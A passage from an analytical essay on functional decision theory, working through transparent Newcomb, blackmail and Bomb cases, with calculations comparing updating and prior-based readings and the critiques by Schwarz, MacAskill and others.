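The equivalence depends on the agent correctly predicting whether she will pay. The driver detects only lies, so someone who sincerely but wrongly expects to pay would get her lift and then keep her money. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agents are clever enough to foresee what they will do in the city.

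Many people nevertheless feel that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because they vividly picture the unclaimed money or because cheating a rescuer is morally wrong, and they conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. This weakens the intuition in favour of paying as much as the intuition against one-boxing. A follower of CDT can be consistent by refusing to pay and taking both boxes. Someone who pays the driver because she cares about keeping promises can also consistently take both boxes, because she loses less than $1,000 in utility by paying, so the two problems have different payoffs for her.

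### The calculation under equation (4)

Equation (4) is the paper's formula for FDT, in which the agent sets the output of her decision function and does not condition on her observation. In this problem, her model has one variable for her response to seeing the large box full and another for her response to seeing it empty. The prediction determines whether the box is full, and therefore which response determines her act. She has seen that the box is full, so she sets the first variable. Let q be her prior probability that she would take both boxes if she saw the large one empty.

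Suppose she sets the response to "one-box". The predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, in which case she finds the million and takes it alone. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves the box empty. Her response to an empty box then takes over, and is worth $1,000q on average. The total is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000q = $990,000 + $10q.

If she sets the response to "two-box", she gets both sums only when the predictor errs. Otherwise she finds an empty box, and the total is

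0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000q = $10,010 + $990q.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the first term of this result as "$110,00", evidently a slip.) One-boxing is far better whatever q is. Since she loses nothing by taking the $1,000 beside an empty box, q should be 1, which makes the totals $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing comes out ahead as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

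The policy reading gives the same answer. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the box is full and take it if the box is empty. This policy has an expected value of $990,010.

The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent maximises contains "OBS = full", which is inconsistent with their calculation. The term would mean that she conditions on seeing the million and so discards every possibility with an empty box, but then q could not appear in either total. Yudkowsky and Soares also say, just before the expression, that she does not condition on what she observes. "OBS = full" does belong in the expressions for CDT and EDT a few lines earlier, so it was most likely carried over from there by mistake. The argument in the text follows equation (4), and taking the expression literally would give the opposite verdict.

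Yudkowsky and Soares also have the agent think of herself as the procedure that runs when she sees a full box, a procedure her body is "(maybe)" carrying out. An agent who had updated would not need the "maybe", because she can see whether the box is full.

### Two ways to update

As with the termite letter, the updating reading doesn't specify whether the agent intervenes or updates first, and the order can change what she does.

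Suppose she intervenes first. She sets her response, recomputes the prediction and the contents of the box, and only then discards the possibilities in which the box is empty. If her response is "one-box", she gets $1,000,000. If it is "two-box", the box was probably empty, but discarding those possibilities leaves only the predictor's mistakes, in which she gets $1,001,000. So she takes both boxes. This is the literal reading of the expression with "OBS = full", and followers of CDT and EDT compare the same two values.

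The method works only because the predictor is fallible. A perfect predictor would never give a full box to a two-boxer, so there would be no possibilities left to average. Arbital stipulates that the predictor might be wrong for a similar reason, so that the agent need not condition on something visibly impossible.

Now suppose she updates first, using the full box as evidence about whatever does not depend on her response, which here means whether the predictor made a mistake. Then she changes her response and recomputes everything that follows from it, including the contents of the box. Pearl's method for counterfactuals takes the steps in this order, and people often reason this way. Someone who sees a lamp shining can infer that the bulb works, and then conclude that the room would be dark if they had left the switch off, even though they can see the light.

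The result depends on what the agent expected of herself. If she was sure she would one-box on seeing the million, she infers from the full box that the predictor was right about her. Had her response been "two-box", an accurate predictor would have left the box empty and she would have got $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so she one-boxes. If she was sure she would two-box, she infers that the predictor made a mistake. Had her response been "one-box", the same mistake would have left the box empty and she would have got $1,000 instead of $1,001,000, so she two-boxes.

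Most agents who update first will one-box. Let r be the agent's prior probability that she would one-box on seeing the million. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the predictor was accurate, given a full box, is

0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01(1 − r)).

When r is one half, this is 99%, the same as before she looked, and one-boxing is clearly better. She takes both boxes only if r is about 1% or less. Suppose 100 of 10,000 players would leave the $1,000. The predictor correctly fills the box for 99 of those 100 and mistakenly fills it for 99 of the other 9,900, so half of the full boxes are mistakes.

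Two sources appear to contradict each other on this problem because they order the steps differently. MacDermott and colleagues report that an agent following "updateful FDT" two-boxes, while according to Arbital an agent following TDT, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, one-boxes even without its updateless extension. MacDermott and colleagues keep the observation as a condition after the intervention. Arbital's agent starts from the full box and reasons that it would have been empty if her algorithm had output "take both". Arbital does not mention that she must also have given one-boxing some real chance beforehand. It warns that an updating agent of this kind won't always get the highest score and just happens to do so here.

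Yudkowsky seems to have had the same view when he first described TDT. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he listed Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems a correct version of the theory would solve. He mentioned updateless decision theory separately, as a possible solution to one of the remaining problems. So he did not think an agent had to give up updating to pay the driver. One-boxing with transparent boxes is therefore not enough to show that a theory is updateless.

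One sentence in the 2017 paper fits an agent who updates first, but the paper's arithmetic and its criticism of EDT do not. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent should consider that she might have seen something different if her action were different, and an agent who updates first does consider this. But if she was confident of one-boxing and had updated on the full box, she would value one-boxing at almost exactly $1,000,000. The paper's figure of about $990,000 still includes the 1% chance of an error that she can see did not happen. Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise EDT because an agent's expectations about her own choice can determine what she does, and they say that FDT does not have this fault. An agent who updates first would have it, since she one-boxes or two-boxes according to what she expected to do.

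### Is subjunctive dependence enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT mainly as a theory about dependence. MacDermott and colleagues object that an FDT agent one-boxes in transparent Newcomb because she does not condition on what she observes, not because of subjunctive dependence.

One way to test this is to leave out the observation and change the kind of dependence. Suppose an evidential agent calculates her expected payoff given how she would respond to a full box, without conditioning on having seen one. The predictor fills the box for 99% of agents who would respond by one-boxing, so she gets the same totals as before, $990,010 if she would one-box and $11,000 if she would two-box, and she one-boxes. She has to condition on her response to a full box rather than on taking one box, because taking one box also includes leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box. A causal agent who intervenes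 on her decision rule gets the same totals, provided the rule was in place for the predictor to examine.

Leaving out the observation is not enough to make an agent take only one box. If we delete "OBS = x" from the formula for CDT, the agent uses the prior to evaluate interventions on her physical act. As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, her act does not affect the prediction, so she takes both boxes even though she has not updated on anything.

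| What the agent imagines changing | If she then conditions on "full" | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Her physical act (causal) | takes both | takes both |
| Her decision rule (causal) | takes both | leaves the $1,000 |
| Her response to a full box (evidential) | takes both | leaves the $1,000 |
| Her function's output (subjunctive) | takes both | leaves the $1,000 |

So the verdict requires two assumptions. The prediction must depend on what the agent imagines changing, and she must not hold the full box fixed while imagining the change. MacDermott and colleagues similarly write that an agent who wants to act as she would have precommitted to act must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning. Subjunctive dependence satisfies the first assumption, but so do other kinds of dependence.

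The objection needs one correction, because an agent can update on seeing the full box and still leave the $1,000. She does so if she lets the box's contents vary when she considers her alternatives and had given one-boxing a reasonable chance. The second assumption is therefore weaker than a refusal to update. Yudkowsky and Soares satisfy it by ranking options according to the prior, which has the advantage that the answer does not depend on what the agent expected herself to do.

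The paper states the assumption openly, listing it as one of two differences between FDT and CDT and repeating it when working through this problem, but does not defend it separately. Its general diagnosis is that EDT agents preserve too many correlations when they imagine alternatives, and CDT agents too few. This does not explain why an EDT agent takes both transparent boxes. She respects the correlation between her choice and the prediction, which is why she one-boxes when the box is opaque. She fails to get the million here because she conditions on what she sees, and a better account of correlations would not help her.

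Supporters of FDT have since been more explicit. Soares's remark about how much not updating contributes appears in the comments on *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*. Demski, replying to a critic, wrote that updateless decision theory already achieves much of what he and his colleagues want in ordinary one-player game trees, where nobody has to reason about a function having an impossible output. The agent chooses the plan that is best as judged at the start of the game, and drops the usual requirement that each part of the plan also be best once she reaches it.

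### The case for leaving the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that one-boxing beside a visible million looks strange, and give three arguments for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares first point out that followers of CDT and EDT would both precommit to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance. MacDermott and colleagues put the gain at $979,010, since an agent who will take both boxes can expect $11,000 and an agent who has bound herself can expect $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.

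The first part of this argument uses the prior, but nobody should object to that, because the agent is choosing a commitment before she has seen anything. The dispute is over the added principle, which applies a ranking made before the observation to a choice made after it. An agent who updates has no reason to accept that principle. She can agree that she should have committed beforehand to taking one box, and still take both because she made no such commitment.

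She might also blame her situation. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that a decision theory is not defective if its followers do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) calls this the Binding Principle. On this view, an agent who can bind herself has an extra option, so it is unsurprising that she does better. If the principle is right, the precommitment argument does not count against CDT or EDT. Meacham rejects the principle, partly because philosophers had made a similar excuse about mixed acts, which had similar problems.

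Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, although economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. If she cannot see into the box, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000, so by her own estimate the blindfold is worth up to $979,000.

The blindfold example works only if the predictor forecasts what the agent will do while wearing the blindfold. As the paper words the rule, the predictor forecasts what she would do on *seeing* both boxes full, and a blindfold does not change that. Even with this small correction, the argument applies only to EDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold and so has no reason to buy one.

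An FDT agent gains nothing from the blindfold either, because she already responds to the full box in the way that looked best before she saw it. More generally, an agent who chooses her policy using her prior probabilities can always ignore an observation, so having it cannot lower the value of her best policy unless the predictor treats her differently just because she can look.

Of the three arguments, this one begs the question least. The EDT agent applies her own standard when she decides to buy the blindfold, and the same standard gives a different answer after she looks. Her two judgments conflict, which is uncomfortable whatever one thinks about updating, but the conflict doesn't show which one she should give up. Someone who thinks she should update will say that she lacked information when she made the earlier judgment.

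The last argument is that one-boxers get more money. Yudkowsky and Soares say it gives the other two arguments "their teeth". To see its assumptions, suppose 2,000 agents face the problem. If the other box is full, 1,000 of them would leave the $1,000 and the other 1,000 would take both boxes. If it is empty, all of them would take the $1,000.

| | Saw a full box | Saw an empty box | Average over all 1,000 |
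|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave the $1,000 | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Would take both | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers are about ninety times richer than two-boxers on average, but only because far more of them saw the million in the box. Among agents who saw a full box, two-boxers each got $1,000 more than one-boxers. Among agents who saw an empty box, both groups got the same amount.

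The average payoff over all 1,000 agents is the expected payoff by the prior. The average over those who saw a full box is the expected payoff after updating, and our agent knows that she is one of them. Choosing which average matters therefore means deciding whether to update, so the argument from utility already assumes evaluation by the prior. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accordingly replies that anyone who actually sees the million does better by following CDT.

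Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument by asking which decision theory a parent would want a beloved daughter to follow, which is presumably the one that makes her rich. Which theory that is depends on what the parent knows. Before the daughter has met the predictor, the parent should hope that she is a one-boxer, but a parent who hears that she is standing in front of two full boxes should hope that she takes both. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) makes this point about closed boxes whose contents the parent knows.

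MacAskill also complained that the paper never fixes what "getting more utility" means. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes compare averages over repeated trials, sometimes lifetime results, and sometimes expected utility from an unspecified point in time. Demski told him that the intended standard was expected utility by the prior for the problem at hand. MacAskill found it striking that the paper did not mention this, and he doubted the standard itself. Suppose someone's prior favours an avocado sandwich, but she has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. Judging by the prior would seem to favour eating the avocado anyway.

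It would not, for the same reason that the updateless agent in the umbrella example makes full use of the forecast. As Demski replied, the policy of eating whichever sandwich she turns out to like has higher expected utility under the prior than always eating avocado. But he conceded that the paper should have included a simple setting that gave its claim about utility an exact meaning. MacAskill is right to complain about the missing standard, though his counterexample fails.

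MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. On this view, the right act is to take both boxes, which also follows from his principle that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring her should take the best one. The right disposition, if she can acquire it early enough, is to take one box. He thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares are really asking what kind of agent to be, it is odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT, which assesses acts. He also doesn't accept FDT as the answer to that question. In his view, the best procedure for an agent to run would be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and would depend on what the world is like and how much computing power she has.

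Demski rejects the idea that the two sides are asking different questions. He thinks a decision problem has to include an account of how agents come to be in it, so that one can compare how different decision procedures perform. A description of someone standing in front of a full box leaves that out. When the account is included, one-boxers have higher average utility. He adds that this supports one-boxing only for someone who agrees to judge procedures by their average performance, which is again the disputed standard. He also argues, without starting from averages, that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set some of them against the others.

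He also names a drawback that only updateless theories have. Followers of EDT can work out what to do from their present beliefs, and followers of CDT can do so from their present beliefs and causal information. An updateless agent who has seen the million also needs the prior by which to judge her response, which the description of her present situation does not include.

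## Blackmail: choosing after the letter has arrived

An agent who updates first usually leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, so FDT's recommendation to leave it does not alone show that FDT is updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss two problems in which the agent receives a blackmailer's letter before she chooses. Their discussion of one of these problems rules out both ways of updating.

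### Mechanical blackmail

In this problem, which comes from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it. Once she starts the program, the agent gets a letter, and only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can prevent publication. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The agent has received the letter.

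Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends them letters. An agent following FDT refuses to pay.

If the blackmailer never errs, nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter, and an agent who conditions on having one cannot calculate a value for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes, and this version is more informative. With probability 0.0009 she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, but she never misjudges a payer. The agent's expected losses under equation (4) are

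pay: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

refuse: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900.

She refuses because refusing costs $100 less than paying, in expectation. At an error rate of ε, refusing has an expected cost of 1,000,000ε dollars, which equals the $1,000 cost of paying when ε is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They evidently meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.

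These sums use the prior. The figure of 0.0009 is the chance that a refuser gets a letter, but the agent already has hers. If she intervenes on her function and then conditions on the letter, she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays at any error rate above zero.

If she updates on the letter before choosing, her choice depends on how she expected herself to respond. She treats the letter as evidence about whether the blackmailer would misjudge her if she were someone who refuses to pay, and she holds the resulting belief fixed while she considers each response.

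If she was sure she would pay, her letter is no evidence of a mistake, because every payer gets one. The chance that the blackmailer would have misjudged her is still 0.0009, so refusing has an expected cost of $900, and she refuses. If she was sure she would refuse, only a mistake can explain the letter, and given that mistake it would have come whatever her response. Refusing therefore costs $1,000,000, and she pays. In both cases she does the opposite of what she expected, whereas with transparent boxes the same method led a confident agent to act as she expected. She refuses only if she was at least about 90% confident that she would pay.

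Yudkowsky and Soares write that their agent refuses "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly". She can know this because she has the letter and knows that she refuses. An agent who first inferred the mistake and then held it fixed would pay. The remark therefore fits only an agent who ranks her options without using what she can infer from the letter about the prediction.

The paper also asks whether an FDT agent would want to switch to CDT temporarily once the letter has arrived. It answers that she would not, because blackmailers would target her more often if FDT were an algorithm that gave in. That answer also relies on the prior. Once she takes the letter as given, switching would save her $999,000.

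The policy reading leads to the same choice. An agent without a letter has nothing to pay for, so the only policies worth comparing are paying and refusing when a letter comes. The expected loss is again $1,000 for paying and $900 for refusing. Mechanical blackmail is therefore strong evidence against the updating reading, but it does not distinguish between the other two.

### Whether she ignores the letter

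Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint that such an agent ignores information by saying that she changes where she intervenes. Their reply is right about much of what a letter could contain. Suppose the blackmailer tossed a coin to decide whether to demand $500 or $2,000, then predicted the agent's response to that demand with the same error rate as before. The agent would act on the amount in the letter, paying $500 but refusing to pay $2,000, because refusing costs $900 in either case.

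She leaves out the fact that, having received a letter, she is among the 0.09% of refusers whom the blackmailer misjudged. The complaint is correct about this. The paper's point that she might have observed something different if she had acted differently does not justify the omission, because an agent who updates first accepts that point and still pays if she expected to refuse.

### The termite letter

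The other problem is XOR Blackmail, where a blackmailer sends the letter to agents who either have termites and would refuse to pay the $1,000, or have none and would pay. If p is the agent's prior probability of termites, paying costs her an average of $1,000(1 − p) more than refusing under equation (4), so she refuses. To see what conditioning on the letter would change, take 100 agents who would pay and 100 who would refuse, with termites in half the houses of each group.

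| | Termites | No termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 50 agents, no letter, lose $1,000,000 | 50 agents, letter, lose $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Would refuse | 50 agents, letter, lose $1,000,000 | 50 agents, no letter, lose nothing | $500,000 |

Across all 200 agents, payers lose $500 more on average than refusers. Among the 100 who hold letters, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent considers only the letter-holders, so she pays. An FDT agent who conditioned on the letter after intervening would also pay.

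Yudkowsky and Soares say the EDT agent pays because she cannot imagine breaking a correlation between her act and the world. But in the whole group, a disposition to pay is not correlated with termites. The correlation appears only among people who received the letter, because the predictor's rule selected them. If paying is a mistake, it comes from updating on the letter, since an evidential agent who asked how people disposed to pay fare in general, without conditioning on the letter, would refuse.

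The paper assumes an infallible predictor and calls the fallible case a trivial exercise. If the predictor is right about the agent's response 99% of the time and p is one half, the expected losses under equation (4) are still $500,500 for paying and $500,000 for refusing. If the agent intervenes and then conditions on the letter, the expected losses become $11,000 for paying and $990,000 for refusing.

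An agent who updates before intervening also refuses, and one passage in the paper seems to describe such an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking the FDT agent, who has termites and the letter, what would have happened if she had paid. She answers that the predictor would not have sent the letter. Under the prior, a payer still gets a letter with probability 1 − p, so she can be sure of her answer only by holding the termites fixed. But the passage explains an outcome after the fact, and the ranking is the same in either order. XOR Blackmail therefore counts against only one version of the updating reading, while the mechanical case counts against both.

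### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, published his criticisms in 2018. In his version of blackmail, the victim can avoid ruin with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never face a similar situation, so refusing cannot deter anyone later. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that a victim who refuses would probably not have been threatened, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He adds that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

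A commenter called James objected that an FDT agent would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer were fallible. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, the agent refuses only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz replied that he needs only one possible case in which the agent refuses a highly reliable blackmailer, and any error rate below that threshold provides one.

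Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT sometimes values an act by looking only at situations in which the agent does not perform it. With a perfect blackmailer, setting the output to "refuse" produces a world without a letter, so all the value of refusing comes from a world in which the agent never gets the chance to refuse. He points out that Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support of FDT, assumes that an agent who supposes an act also supposes that it happens.

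This objection applies to equation (4) as printed, where the options are acts, but it is much weaker on the policy reading. Someone with the policy of refusing if a letter comes still has that policy when none comes, so supposing that she has it never produces a world in which she lacks it. The objection also would not apply to an agent who intervened and then conditioned on the letter, since she would consider only worlds in which she has to respond. Schwarz's separate worry, that the agent must suppose a mathematical impossibility, applies to every reading.

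Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. If 10,000 people would pay the mechanical blackmailer and 10,000 would refuse, all the payers get letters and lose $10,000,000 in total, while nine of the refusers get letters and lose $9,000,000 in total. Refusers do slightly better on average across everybody, but a thousand times worse among people who get letters. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count the threats it avoids. To judge a decision theory, though, he prefers to compare results across many problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He says he cannot prove that his test is better.

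As with the transparent boxes, choosing between these averages means choosing whether to update. The paper tries to settle this by restricting the comparison to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. A refuser who never hears from the blackmailer has done nothing, so "behaviour" must include what she would have done. The manuscript that Schwarz refereed referred explicitly to actual and counterfactual behaviour. That standard suits a theory whose followers evaluate their responses before knowing which situation they will face.

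Schwarz also notes that someone can set out to punish users of FDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) answers that every such problem has a mirror image that punishes users of CDT, and that the two cancel if they get equal weight. This answer is reasonable if one accepts the equal weights, but it does not help with the 20,000 people above, because the two scores there come from the same problem.

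Schwarz observes that a vengeful CDT agent would also refuse blackmail, and blackmailers would leave her alone. In the mechanical case, she would have to value exposing the blackmailer at more than $999,000. She can update on the letter and still refuse. James complained that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for achieving them. The complaint is fair against using revenge to repair a decision theory, but Schwarz claims only that an agent can succeed against blackmailers without FDT.

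### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so under FDT he should have children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives here than followers of CDT.

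The man can hardly doubt that he exists. If he intervened on his function and then conditioned on his existence, he would conclude that he exists whatever FDT recommends, and would stay childless. Schwarz's verdict holds only if the man's existence varies in the hypothetical, as the letter's arrival does.

James replied that the father cannot have faced the same choice, because the father's own existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to think the choices were the same. It is hard to settle whether FDT gives the verdict Schwarz claims, because that depends on how closely two people's decisions must match to count as outputs of one function, and the FDT paper has no rule for that.

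### Could the person with the letter be hypothetical?

The best-known reply to Schwarz came in January 2019 from dxu, a user of the forum LessWrong, in the thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. According to dxu, Schwarz unknowingly assumes that once someone is in a situation, the circumstances that led to it are irrelevant.

To show that an outcome can depend on something that never happens, dxu imagines a superintelligence that gives someone $500 if it predicts that she would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. She and Kasparov never play, but the money depends on how the game would go. One could tell the same story from the point of view of the person in the imagined game, who cannot tell that it is imaginary. Likewise, dxu argues, a blackmail problem never specifies whether the person holding the letter is real. She almost certainly is if she pays, but if she refuses, she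 is very probably a hypothetical version of someone who never received a letter.

Schwarz replied in 2020 that he does think the history of a situation is generally irrelevant to the right choice, and that dxu had given no argument against this. He is sure that he is real, and nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The chess example shows that payoffs can depend on hypothetical behaviour, which Schwarz had never denied, but it does not follow that someone who has the letter should still give weight to the cases where it never came.

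Taken literally, dxu's suggestion would make refusal possible for an agent who does update. Another participant in the thread pointed out that if the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation, the agent may be that simulation, and under CDT she may then have reason to refuse on behalf of the original. If the original would pay, refusing saves $1,000 when the agent is the simulation and loses an extra $999,000 when she is not, so she should refuse only if she is more than 99.9% sure she is the simulation. With one simulation and one original, both looking at a letter, she has no basis for being that sure. She could be surer if she already expected the original to refuse, since real letters would then be rare. The participant also noted that many predictions involve no simulation (a blackmailer might notice that someone looks nervous), and that the paper never bases its case on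 this idea.

Others in the thread argued that it is logically impossible for an FDT agent to receive a letter, so her losses cannot count against the theory. One commenter argued instead that if only payers get letters, someone with a letter is certain to pay, and she has a choice only if we erase the information that the letter has come. This is an argument for ranking by the prior, but it works only if the blackmailer is perfect. A fallible blackmailer occasionally sends a letter to a refuser, so an agent who knows the letter has come can still either pay or refuse. Another commenter pointed out that the paper covers that case too.

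### Blackmail as a game

In the exchange that MIRI published in 2017, Soares's anonymous correspondent suggested that people's decision theories might be fine, and that people were only failing to formalise problems with very good predictors. On this view, game theorists would get the right answer once such a problem was fully specified. In mechanical blackmail, the answer depends on which requirement game theorists impose. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

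| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer sends the letter | blackmailer +$1,000, victim −$1,000 | both −$1,000,000 |
| Blackmailer does nothing | both $0 | both $0 |

This game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of plans where neither player gains by changing plans alone. In one, the victim would pay and the blackmailer sends the letter. In the other, the victim would refuse and the blackmailer does nothing. Game theorists often add subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be best from every point the game could reach. Paying is best after a letter arrives, so only the first equilibrium meets this requirement. The requirement has the same effect as updating on the letter. An agent following equation (4) drops it, and because the blackmailer responds to a correct prediction of her plan, she can choose as though she were moving first.

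A July 2026 post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, develops this comparison by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A "straight" predictor, like the one in the ordinary Newcomb problem, foresees what the agent will do and changes nothing she can see. A "counterfactual" predictor works out what she would do in a situation that may never occur and, according to the post, amounts to another player giving the best response to her plan. Updating begins to matter close to the boundary between the two, since an observation that a straight predictor cannot influence gives no information about the prediction.

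The post's main example is ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but loses money if the company refuses. The extortionist therefore attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. A company that always refuses is safe unless the extortionist makes a mistake, which happens once in a trillion trillion times. The company then suffers a large loss that paying $100 would have prevented. The post treats this loss as the downside of a good policy and sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". It presents whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial as an old question in game theory, which the word "rational" does not settle.

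Critics can accept nearly all of this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), grants that it is better to be someone who would refuse a $100 demand from a reliable predictor, but holds that paying is still rational once the demand has arrived. The game explains why a refuser sometimes loses heavily, but it does not show that she should keep to her plan in those cases.

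The 2026 post also objects that cases such as Schwarz's, with ruin on one side and $1 on the other, frighten people into choosing the safe option. A commenter on Schwarz's blog had already proposed a milder case, which Schwarz restated. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She would have paid him only $10 if she had worked out that FDT recommends keeping the money. Under FDT, Fred compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9, even though he already has the $20 and Alice cannot take it back. Nobody faces ruin here, but the disagreement remains, because someone who updates on having the $20 keeps all of it.

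The post proposes its own version of FDT, called "pragmatic FDT". The agent first works out what she would do under CDT and what she could expect from it. She then looks for things, such as a predictor's simulation, that demonstrably compute the same function as her decision process, perhaps with the inputs and outputs relabelled. For each match, she finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs, allowing for the chance that the match is not real. She adopts that mapping if it beats the CDT default. Pragmatic FDT resembles the policy reading that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer in their footnotes, because the agent chooses a whole mapping.

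The recipe does not specify whether she takes the letter into account when she calculates these expected utilities. Refusing the mechanical blackmailer beats the default by $100 if she leaves the letter out, but costs $999,000 more than paying if she includes it. The post's defence of the ransomware victim assumes that she leaves it out. However, the post also states that an agent whom others try to extort using predictions ignores the match and falls back on CDT, which means paying once she has the letter.

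## The Bomb case: choosing when the result of each act is certain

An agent who refuses the mechanical blackmailer knows what she will lose, because the letter has already come. The philosopher William MacAskill's 2019 *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* introduced a case of the same kind in which the agent loses her life, and people still argue over it.

### MacAskill's case

The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, once ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise left both boxes empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, it explained that it had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent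 has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she cannot gain a useful reputation.

An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays the $100. MacAskill says that an agent who follows FDT takes Left and burns. He reasons that, under FDT, if her algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100.

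MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation in Bomb is far less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. It also violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the utility each act will bring her should take the act with the highest utility. He regards this principle as a constraint on any plausible decision theory, because expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty and such an agent has none. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that one could write a very similar principle for near certainty.

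Guaranteed Payoffs is itself disputed, however. It also implies that an agent should take both boxes when both are transparent and full, and that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her money, as several people pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's post. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, added a case with small stakes. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin in which she wins $2 or loses $1, but it will pay her only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. If she loses, paying gains her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. But the bet is worth 50 cents on average to someone who would pay, and nothing to someone who would back out.

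### Before and after she sees the bomb

To compare the two boxes, let D be the finite cost in dollars of burning to death, and let ε = 10⁻²⁴ be the predictor's error rate. Assume also that the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left, and that she would take Left if she found it empty, since that is free and harmless.

Under equation (4), she sets her response to a visible bomb and uses her prior. Her expected costs are

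take Left: ε × D

take Right: (1 − ε) × $100.

If her response is "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresees it and leaves the box empty, and she dies only if it errs. If her response is "Right", she almost certainly finds a bomb and pays $100. Left has the lower expected cost as long as D, the dollar cost she assigns to burning to death, is below about $10²⁶. If D is a trillion dollars, the expected cost of Left is a trillionth of a dollar.

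So FDT doesn't recommend Left to everyone. One commenter compared the case to a button that pays $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter expected most people to refuse to press it, and attributed this to a bias about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. But if someone has thought it over and still would not accept that risk for $100, her D is above the threshold, and under FDT she takes Right.

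The policy reading gives the same answer. Taking Left whatever she sees has an expected loss of εD. Taking Right only when there is a bomb has an expected loss of almost $100, because the predictor foresees that response and places the bomb.

If she intervenes on her function and then discards every possibility without a bomb, Left costs D and Right costs $100, so she takes Right. CDT and EDT compare the same two costs. On this version of the updating reading, FDT satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, and MacAskill's objection does not apply to it.

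### Inferring the predictor's mistake first

If the agent updates before intervening, she uses the bomb as evidence about whether the predictor erred. She then holds that conclusion fixed, while the bomb itself can vary with her response.

| | If her response were "Left" | If her response were "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor was right about her | Left is empty, no cost | bomb in Left, she pays $100 |
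| The predictor was wrong about her | bomb in Left, she dies | Left is empty, no cost |

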